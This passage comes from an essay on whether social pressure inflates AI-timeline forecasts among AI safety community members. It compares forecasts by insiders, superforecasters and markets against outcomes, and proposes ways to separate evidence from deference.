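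To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of mood, researchers would need forecasters to give probabilities for the same dates, under the same definition, on a regular schedule that includes months when nothing notable happened. They would also need each person's forecasts from before and after talking to colleagues. If most of the change came after people read a report but before they discussed it, the evidence probably caused it. If it came after the discussion, researchers could check whether anyone had contributed new information.

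Forecasters could also record in advance how new evidence would change their forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, could write down the probability they would give to expert-beating AI before 2028 if a better measurement put Anthropic's progress at 1.3 times its historical rate, the bottom of METR's range, and the probability they would give if it were 3 times, the top. Once the measurement arrived, anyone could compare their new forecasts with the recorded ones. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project has already accepted a similar standard. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when AI will automate coding, the forecaster replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but added that uncertainty might still rise if timelines came to look longer, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

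## Forecasts compared with outcomes and with outsiders

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, but people inside and outside the movement have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and dangerous capabilities, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If social pressure makes members expect AGI too soon, it should probably also make them consistently overestimate what the next few models will be able to do, and by more than outsiders do. On questions about what AI can do, both groups have more often underestimated progress, and outsiders have usually been further off.

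### Accuracy and direction

Forecasters usually compare their records using a *proper* scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. One example is the Brier score, which squares each error. Such a score measures accuracy but doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose half of a set of events happen. Someone who says 70% every time and someone who says 30% every time both score 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29. Comparing each person's average forecast with how often the events happened shows that the first was 20 points too high and the second 20 points too low.

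An unbiased forecaster's median for a quantity such as a benchmark score should be too low about half the time. If the questions are independent, it would be too low on at least nine out of ten only about 1% of the time (11 / 1,024), so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. But the questions may not be independent. One strong new model can raise ten benchmark scores in a week, and the ten results are then closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

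*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares the crowd's forecasts with outcomes on 69 resolved questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting site. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Most of the computing questions were odd measures of AI progress because they concerned supercomputers that scientists use for simulations.

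An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, is closer to a test of the movement, because AI safety experts answered them alongside the site's top forecasters. Prieto found no bias there either, and the average score on questions about quantities was much better (1.77 against 0.70, where higher is better). But only 11 such questions had resolved, and they may have been easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard of AI forecasters (*How well can large language models predict the future?*) gives less credit for good answers to easy questions. Without a similar adjustment, we can learn little from the two Metaculus scores about who forecasts better.

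### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The experts and superforecasters can loosely stand in for members and outsiders, because about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

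By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
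| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. If the four results were independent, you could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of trusting the experts on AI. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they may amount to a single surprise, with a ratio of about 3 to 1. A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally should now be between 75% and 98% confident that the experts are the better guide to benchmarks. Most of that range comes from not knowing how closely the questions are related.

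Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from technology in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This fits the view that the AI experts were simply enthusiasts who got lucky.

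The typical person in either group also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters from the company Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in mid-2022, and it was 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that over the whole exercise, which ran until 2023, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, while the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress the most.

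Some people in the movement have concluded that superforecasters' opinions about AI should count for almost nothing, because they believe skill at predicting wars and elections doesn't transfer. One former Metaculus employee recalled asking professional forecasters about AI and finding that many hardly knew the arguments for expecting it to transform the world, and weren't interested in them. The best reply was that superforecasters are still a reasonable starting point, and that somebody should work out how far to adjust for their misses on AI. Another point in the reply was that the members' reasoning is circular, because people who trust only those whose arguments seem right to them will end up trusting those who already agree with them.

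### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person takes. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

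This was partly a delay in measurement, because Anthropic had already announced Mythos before the survey began. But the panel's longer-term forecast also looks slow compared with its shorter-term one. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the second half of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. These are medians of separate answers, so each expert may have been consistent, but as a group they expected progress to slow sharply as soon as the year ended.

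The superforecasters predicted 2028 for the same milestone, so they no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had. They seem to have been learning from their mistakes.

An early question to the panel also showed how easily a survey can misstate outsiders' opinions. It asked what share of the panel would eventually agree that the world matched a given scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as if they were the scenario's probability. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will agree and someone who sees a one in four chance that everyone will agree would both answer 25%. The physicist titotal, who criticised the *AI 2027* model, published an explanation of the error, and the institute corrected *Introducing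 LEAP*.

Todd ranks the groups in a similar order over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders mostly did not. Todd thinks you would have done well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. If financial incentives shorten timelines, company leaders should expect progress too soon, and they did, though only slightly.

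### Forecasters with short timelines

The best evidence about people like the movement's members comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results. Most of the 421 forecasters had heard of the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of this going extremely badly above 10%. If enthusiasm or alarm inflates forecasts, this group's forecasts should have been inflated.

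| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | high |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | low |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | slightly low |
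| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | low |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | high |

Five of the seven forecasts were too low. That would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious, but it is better evidence that their forecasts weren't badly inflated. If a bias toward fast change had given each forecast a 75% chance of being too high, two or fewer would have been too high only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 1% suggests, because a single trend affects most of the forecasts and two of the misses were tiny.

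The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The largest error, on biological and similar weapons, was again an underestimate.

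Within the survey, people who expected such machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be chance. This gives critics little evidence that short timelines go with worse judgement about the coming year, though it doesn't settle whose AGI dates are better. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster Clarke's respondents often deferred to, came third out of 421.

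The AI Futures Project and AI Digest helped write the analysis, so it isn't a fully independent audit. But anyone can look up the benchmark scores, and the analysis includes the forecasts that went badly. No one can score AI Digest's new 2026 survey until the year ends.

Cotra has scored ten of her own predictions for 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one that she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the mathematics Olympiad. It could probably make a cheap visual novel, but it was far from being able to organise a wedding. She thought it had met her 20% prediction about publishable mathematics "in spirit".

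Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, although people she respected had told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish. The number of milestones reached is less striking, since her probabilities implied about five by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) and roughly four had been reached by August, with a short film likely to follow. She also judged her own predictions, with help from two AI models, and several of the verdicts were close.

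### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough dated detail to check, and its authors were among the first to do so. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. They raised the 65% to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

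Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace of progress gives an adjusted date. In the scenario, AI starts to take over AI research in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, until late 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, which would shift to about mid-2029 at 65% of the pace.

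The grade depends heavily on the authors' choices. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% (their median was 84%), but the authors thought this was a worse method. By August they had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the real figure was 74.5%. Removing old misses tends to raise the average, so some of the improvement between February and August may not reflect faster progress.

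A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the authors' own forecasts were too early, because the scenario was faster than they expected. It reaches AI better than top experts in late 2027, about 30 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. Taking the middle of that year, this was about 39 months after publication, which implied 77% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 40%. The February and July grades fall between those two figures. But a reader who mistook the scenario for the forecast expected progress to be about 50% faster than it was.

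A person in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors has been tracking 53 of its predictions. By spring 2026, the tracker counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 showed only early signs of coming true, and nobody could test the remaining 9. Counting the confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions as successes gives a rate of 51% for all the predictions, or 87% for those with a clear verdict. Most predictions about capabilities were running late, while some about security had come true early. For example, Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a fictional model in the scenario gained similar skills.

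An outside grader assessed Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the other famous early forecast, two years after publication. Of eight major predictions, the grader judged three on track, two open, two too early to assess and one wrong, the prediction that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. As the grader admitted, concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard tends to leave out the strategic claims that may matter more.

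### A slower forecast of the same event

The forecast by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is easier to compare with the *AI 2027* team's than most outsiders' forecasts are, because it used the same definition of a superhuman coder and adapted the team's models. FutureSearch's forecasters met Kokotajlo and Lifland in Berkeley before publication. They expected a superhuman coder in 2032, later than any of the authors did, because they thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress.

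During 2025, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts moved toward FutureSearch's. By January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032, almost the same as FutureSearch's, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. In April, both men moved their dates earlier again, and FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2031. These changes weaken the interpretation, plausible in January, that the outsiders had been right and the insiders were catching up.

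FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* explains the change partly by events that resembled the scenario. In the scenario, for example, the US government sidelines people who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, although a judge later blocked this. The resemblance is real but loose, and a long scenario offers many chances for a loose match. FutureSearch's forecaster admits that there is no way to measure how many of the details came true. A one-year change seems about right for such evidence. Nobody can yet say whose date was better, because all the dates are still in the future.

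### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Hardly anyone had forecast this. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast. Even supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the median expert put it at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. A doubling doesn't settle whether progress will triple. But the movement's own forecasters had also thought a doubling very unlikely so soon, so both groups underestimated the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the doubling puts AI's contribution to research about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

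The estimate has serious limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team studied internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

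Small differences in this number lead people to very different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that growth in computing power supplies part of overall progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Those improvements depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra settles on perhaps 10 times, to allow for the easiest ideas having been found first and for uncertainty about AI's share.

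If the calculation uses 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour speeds up by a factor of about 3 before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12, which fits the higher figure, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Cotra now works at METR, though she had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. People who estimate a factor of 3 and people who estimate 10 can both accept the report and still disagree about whether 2027 will be extraordinary.

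### Benchmarks and the rest of the world

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still reply that benchmark scores don't measure effects on the world. Benchmarks have clear goals and quick feedback, which most jobs lack. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes they reviewed that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Cotra's list shows the same pattern, with AI far ahead of schedule in mathematics but nowhere near planning a wedding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models are getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

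Revenue is the best evidence against the strong version of this reply. Customers pay for usefulness, and the AI Digest forecasters, who were far more bullish than most people, underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure they saw was a few months old. But Epoch AI estimates that even from a current figure, growth at the top of the range many had assumed would have produced about $19 billion, compared with the actual $30 billion. Sales can grow enormously, though, without AI coming close to replacing the people who buy it. The same forecasters also expected the public to care roughly three times as much about AI as it did, which looks like a mistake that people who talk about AI all day would make.

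By the same reasoning, two forecasters can agree about next year and disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. He disagrees with Lifland mainly about how much benchmark progress means, and less about how fast scores will rise. Benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, so both can have excellent records until it is clear whether the effects on the world have arrived.

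### What a good record leaves open

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped the persuasion tournament would reveal whose long-term views to trust. It found that accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

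The resolved questions also come from a single period of rapid AI progress, which makes them much weaker evidence about who understands AI than the same number of questions spread over a boom, a slump and a recovery. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have looked accurate on every row of the tournament's table. A stall in 2028 would probably make people with short timelines wrong about benchmarks, revenue and research automation all at once.

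Accuracy is a poor test for social pressure, because a biased group can be right. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some advance, but most people read it too cautiously and halve the odds, which gives 11%. A member of the movement makes the same mistake, then spends a month with excited friends whose enthusiasm leads the member to double the odds, back to the correct 20%. The member would score better than the outsider on average under any proper scoring rule, even though the friends offered no evidence.

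So the record can't show that members formed their views well. It is more useful for testing the claim that social pressure has pushed their beliefs far past the truth. The claim fits the record poorly for forecasts a year or two ahead, but remains open for AGI dates. Anyone who still defends it has to explain why the pressure would distort members' beliefs about 2035 but not about next year. One possible explanation is that only the near-term forecasts will be checked soon enough to embarrass people.

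### Asking the markets

Investors lose money when they are wrong and mostly don't care what anyone in Berkeley thinks, so their prices seem a good source of outside opinion. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI. If people think they will soon be much richer, or dead, they have less reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract money. In a standard model:

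real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. An annual risk of extinction adds to the rate in the same way as impatience does.

The argument works well against near-certainty and badly against moderate probabilities. Take impatience of 1% a year, *γ* = 1 and ordinary growth of 1.5%, which give a rate of 2.5%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 20% a year starting in five years, the thirty-year rate would be about 18%. But a bond is worth most to people in the future where AI *doesn't* make them rich, so that future dominates the price:

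| Chance of the AI boom | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 7.7% |

From 2023 to 2025, the real rate on thirty-year American government bonds was roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. In this model, rates that low are hard to reconcile with investors believing there is an 80% chance of an imminent boom. If they believed the chance was 20%, the effect on rates would be difficult to detect, because deficits and inflation fears can move rates by as much as AI would.

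Other objections apply even at high probabilities. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would push rates down. Someone who expects a catastrophe could borrow and spend now, but banks won't lend most people much on that basis. And a trader who correctly bets on higher rates may lose money for years before others notice.

In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means investors had lowered either their forecasts of growth or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, good or bad. Most members would react to an impressive new AI model in the opposite way. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because there were few releases and other news also moved the bond market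 in those weeks.

Share prices are evidence for the opposite view, but they don't show when investors expect AGI. Investors who value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars expect large profits, which could come from AGI or from very popular software.

Prediction markets at least cover specific events, and people find their prices hard to beat. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined forecasters on ForecastBench, which scores both AI models and people. For some questions, the forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none beat it by more than luck would explain.

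Long-term markets are much less reliable, because a bet ties up money. Suppose a trader is 70% confident of AGI by a date nine years away and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. To this trader, a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then is worth 0.70 / 1.05⁹, or about 45 cents, now. The opposite contract is worth about 19 cents. The trader will therefore buy "yes" only below 45 cents and bet against it only when "yes" is above 81 cents, and has no reason to correct any price in between. Some markets pay interest on deposits, which narrows the gap, but no market can pay winners who have died. A price for AGI by 2035 may therefore mostly reflect traders' reluctance to lock up their money, though a price for a benchmark result next June is worth taking seriously.

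## Procedures for testing a person or a group

To find out how much of a forecast came from other people, someone has to record what people believe before they hear one another, then see what changes. A good track record or a market price doesn't show this. The procedures don't require knowing when AGI will arrive, and they work just as well on a department full of sceptics as on the movement.

### One member's estimate

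Ruth, an imaginary software engineer, joined a reading group on AI safety two years ago. In December 2026 she tells people that her median is 2029, meaning she gives a 50% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by the end of that year.

She starts by writing down her independent impression. She spends a weekend on METR's report, the likely bottlenecks and what AI can do at her own job, without asking anyone's opinion. She can't forget two years of conversation, so she first estimates how much further AI has to go and how fast it is improving, then works out a date from those estimates. If she began with the date, she would probably find reasons for 2029. She ends up with a 20% probability by the end of 2029.

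The gap between 20% and 50% doesn't show that she is biased. Other people's opinions have raised her odds by a factor of 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is reasonable if those people had enough evidence of their own.

She then lists the people who influenced her: Kokotajlo, two friends from the reading group, her housemate, and a podcaster who interviews AI company staff. Both friends and the housemate tell her they got their dates from Kokotajlo, which leaves her with two sources. If all five people contributed equally to the factor of 4, each multiplied her odds by the fifth root of 4, or about 1.32. Two sources give 1.32² = 1.74, so her odds should be 0.25 × 1.74 = 0.44, or 30%. Most of the 20 points she has lost came from double counting, unless her friends had checked Kokotajlo's reasoning.

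Ruth should also list the people whose views she moves away from. Geoffrey Miller called this "anti-deference" in a comment on Clarke's post. His example was a community that dismisses Gary Marcus and reacts to his doubts about deep learning by expecting AGI even sooner. Ruth notices that nobody on her list expects late dates. She adds the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with the same weight as her other sources but in the opposite direction, and her estimate drops to 25%.

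Next Ruth writes half a page arguing for later dates and shows it to an economist who expects such AI after 2050. The economist rejects her first draft, which says that AI only repeats its training data. The economist's real objection is that AI improves fastest at tasks with clear answers, which make up a small part of most jobs, and the economist accepts a second draft that says so. Ruth had paid little attention to the fact that most of the tasks METR studied had clear answers, so she lowers her independent impression from 20% to 16%. With the same allowance for other people's opinions, her overall estimate is now 20% and her median is 2034.

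If she had failed after several drafts, the reason might have been that she had learned the sceptics' case only from people who reject it. The economist might also have been hard to please, so it would have been worth trying a second sceptic.

Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. She sees a 25% chance that by the end of 2027 her company will let AI run a three-month project, including the talks with the customer. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 41%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 13%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her present 20%. If she later makes only the upward change, she should suspect the reading group's influence, although other news could also explain it.

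When someone asks for her timeline, Ruth can now say, "16% by the end of 2029 on my own, 20% after partly deferring to Kokotajlo, a podcaster and a panel of experts." Clarke suggested wordings like this, including one for people who defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, and one for people who have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to. Emrik warned in the comments that the two kinds of estimate "bleed into each other over time", which is a good reason to write both down.

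Ruth's 20% isn't necessarily more accurate than her old 50%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues probably know far more about AI than she does, so she may decide to give their views much more weight and end up close to 50% again. She would then be deferring to one group on purpose, knowing that her friends' agreement added little evidence. Clarke's survey didn't measure how much deference changes people's estimates, so nobody knows whether Ruth's numbers are typical.

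### Forecasts before and after a discussion

A group can do something similar in an afternoon. Each member privately writes down a forecast and the main evidence for it. After the group talks, each member privately writes down a second forecast and anything they learned.

Suppose five people begin with medians of 2028, 2031, 2034, 2038 and 2045, and end with 2029, 2030, 2031, 2031 and 2033. The spread would narrow even without bias, because people who trust one another equally should move toward the average. But the average has also moved, from 2035 to 2031. If nobody can name a fact or argument that was new to them, they most likely followed the most confident or most admired person in the group. They may have had a good reason to do so, such as that person's better forecasting record.

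To test whether people are deferring to others, an organiser could show one group only the others' forecasts and another group only their arguments, with the dates removed. If the first group changes its forecasts as much as the second, its members are deferring, whatever reasons they give.

The organiser should also ask everyone to guess the group's median. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did this in a survey of experts on the probability of digital minds by 2040. The forecasting experts guessed that their peers' median was 30.4%, which was too high. The report also suggests that in some settings people hesitate to state short timelines for digital minds, which would make such timelines seem rarer than they are. If members of a reading group think their friends expect AGI in 2028, but the friends privately say 2033, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance, although members could also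 guess wrong because they have heard only the loudest people in the group.

Toby Ord's 2017 exercise in Oxford collected private forecasts. A version for timelines that also records what people say after discussion is still only a proposal.

### Before and after joining

A single survey can't show whether joining the movement changes people's beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about AI safety, so researchers need to survey the same people before and after they join.

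*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 9 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

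Kestin and Soares also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they took as a sign that these people had really changed their minds. But people swept along by a persuasive speaker also become more confident. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them or because they were easier to sway. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have affected the answers even though the survey was anonymous. The survey also had no comparison group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and its questions were about danger rather than dates.

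A better version would send a transcript to a random half of the people who sign up and invite the rest to the talk. If the attendees' views shifted more than the readers', the difference would come from hearing the case in person. That difference would still include the effects of the speaker's charm and the audience's reactions, but not the effect of the arguments, which both groups receive.

For a longer test, researchers could follow applicants to a training programme for AI safety researchers and compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. Suppose that over a year, the people who got in raise their chance of AGI by 2031 from 35% to 50%, while those who missed out go from 33% to 43%. News about AI presumably explains the 10-point rise in both groups, so the programme added about 5 points. Without the second group for comparison, a critic would have attributed all 15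 points to the movement.

The 5 points could still come from learning, in which case they should last after people move back home. If they came from the company people kept, they should fade. Forgetting would also make them fade, so researchers should test what people remember.

Researchers should also ask recruits about something unrelated to AI, such as when fusion power will be commercially available. If recruits gave early dates for fusion before joining the movement, general optimism about technology may explain part of their AI timelines. Some people apparently expect more disasters of every kind, too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a group of forecasters in which the most worried third about AI gave a seemingly unrelated catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least worried third gave it 0.01%. This longer study of people who join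 the movement also remains a proposal.

### Showing people a peer's forecast

Aaron Mai, who commented on Clarke's post, proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would ask effective altruists for their probability of some claim about AI, show them someone else's probability, then ask again. The other person might be an AI expert, a professor in another field or a member of the public, and might or might not be an effective altruist.

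Mai's benchmark is to multiply one's own odds by the other person's. Suppose participants start at 40%, and researchers show a random half of them a peer who says 70% and the other half an equally qualified peer who says 30%. Under this rule, the first half should rise to 61% and the second half should fall to 22%. If they move to 58% and 35% instead, the 70% forecast has multiplied participants' odds by about 2.1, while the 30% forecast has divided them by only 1.2. That would be good evidence that members listen more readily to people who expect AGI soon.

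A finding that participants give more weight to peers with short timelines wouldn't show that they are wrong to do so. They may have noticed that people with short timelines have forecast AI benchmarks better. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing peers with similar forecasting records and telling participants about those records.

The rule is a less reliable standard than the comparison between the two halves, because it works only for people with separate evidence. Under the rule, a participant at 80% who sees a peer at 70% should go *up* to 90%, but if both have read the same reports, 75% is a sensible answer. Researchers therefore need to know what both people had read before they can call someone irrational for falling short of the rule's answer. They could avoid this problem by inventing a forecasting question and giving each person different clues, though people may behave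 differently when the question has nothing to do with their friends.

Another variation would separate learning from fear of standing out. Half of the participants would answer privately, and the other half would know that their colleagues will see their second answer. The peer's forecast is equally informative in both cases, so any extra movement toward it in the public group would be conformity.

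Mai's experiment is still only a proposal, but it would be cheap to run. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment with the same basic steps, in which 377 people gave a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and gave a revised belief, 160 times each. Participants took about 40 minutes and earned about $10 each. Nobody could answer 160 different questions about AGI, so a study of timelines would need more people or a wider range of AI milestones.

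### Judging arguments without names

To test whether members accept arguments because of who makes them, researchers could collect short written cases for early and late dates and remove the authors' names and employers. They would also have to rewrite phrases that reveal which community an author belongs to. Outsiders who know some machine learning but have no stake in the movement would then score each case. Members would score the same cases, with the names left on for a random half of them.

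Suppose members give an argument for 2028 an average of 8 out of 10 when they know that a famous forecaster wrote it and 5 when they don't. The name raises the average by 3 points. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because a good reputation is evidence for claims that a reader can't check. The increase is harder to justify if members are scoring only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If members still scored arguments for early dates much higher than outsiders did when neither group saw names, members might be biased toward the conclusion. They might also understand the arguments better, or the outsiders might be biased against early dates.

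Blind judging of timeline arguments has been proposed but not tried. The closest anyone has come may be Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. The judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and this test needs judges who can do that. But the announcement said that a different panel might reasonably have chosen differently. If judges disagree that much, they would need to score many essays before anyone could detect the effect of an author's name.

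### Eight weeks of arguing

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

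This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree on how to investigate their disagreement. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

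They also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. They came up with about 250 ideas. For the best of these, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about catastrophe if the event happened.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
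| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

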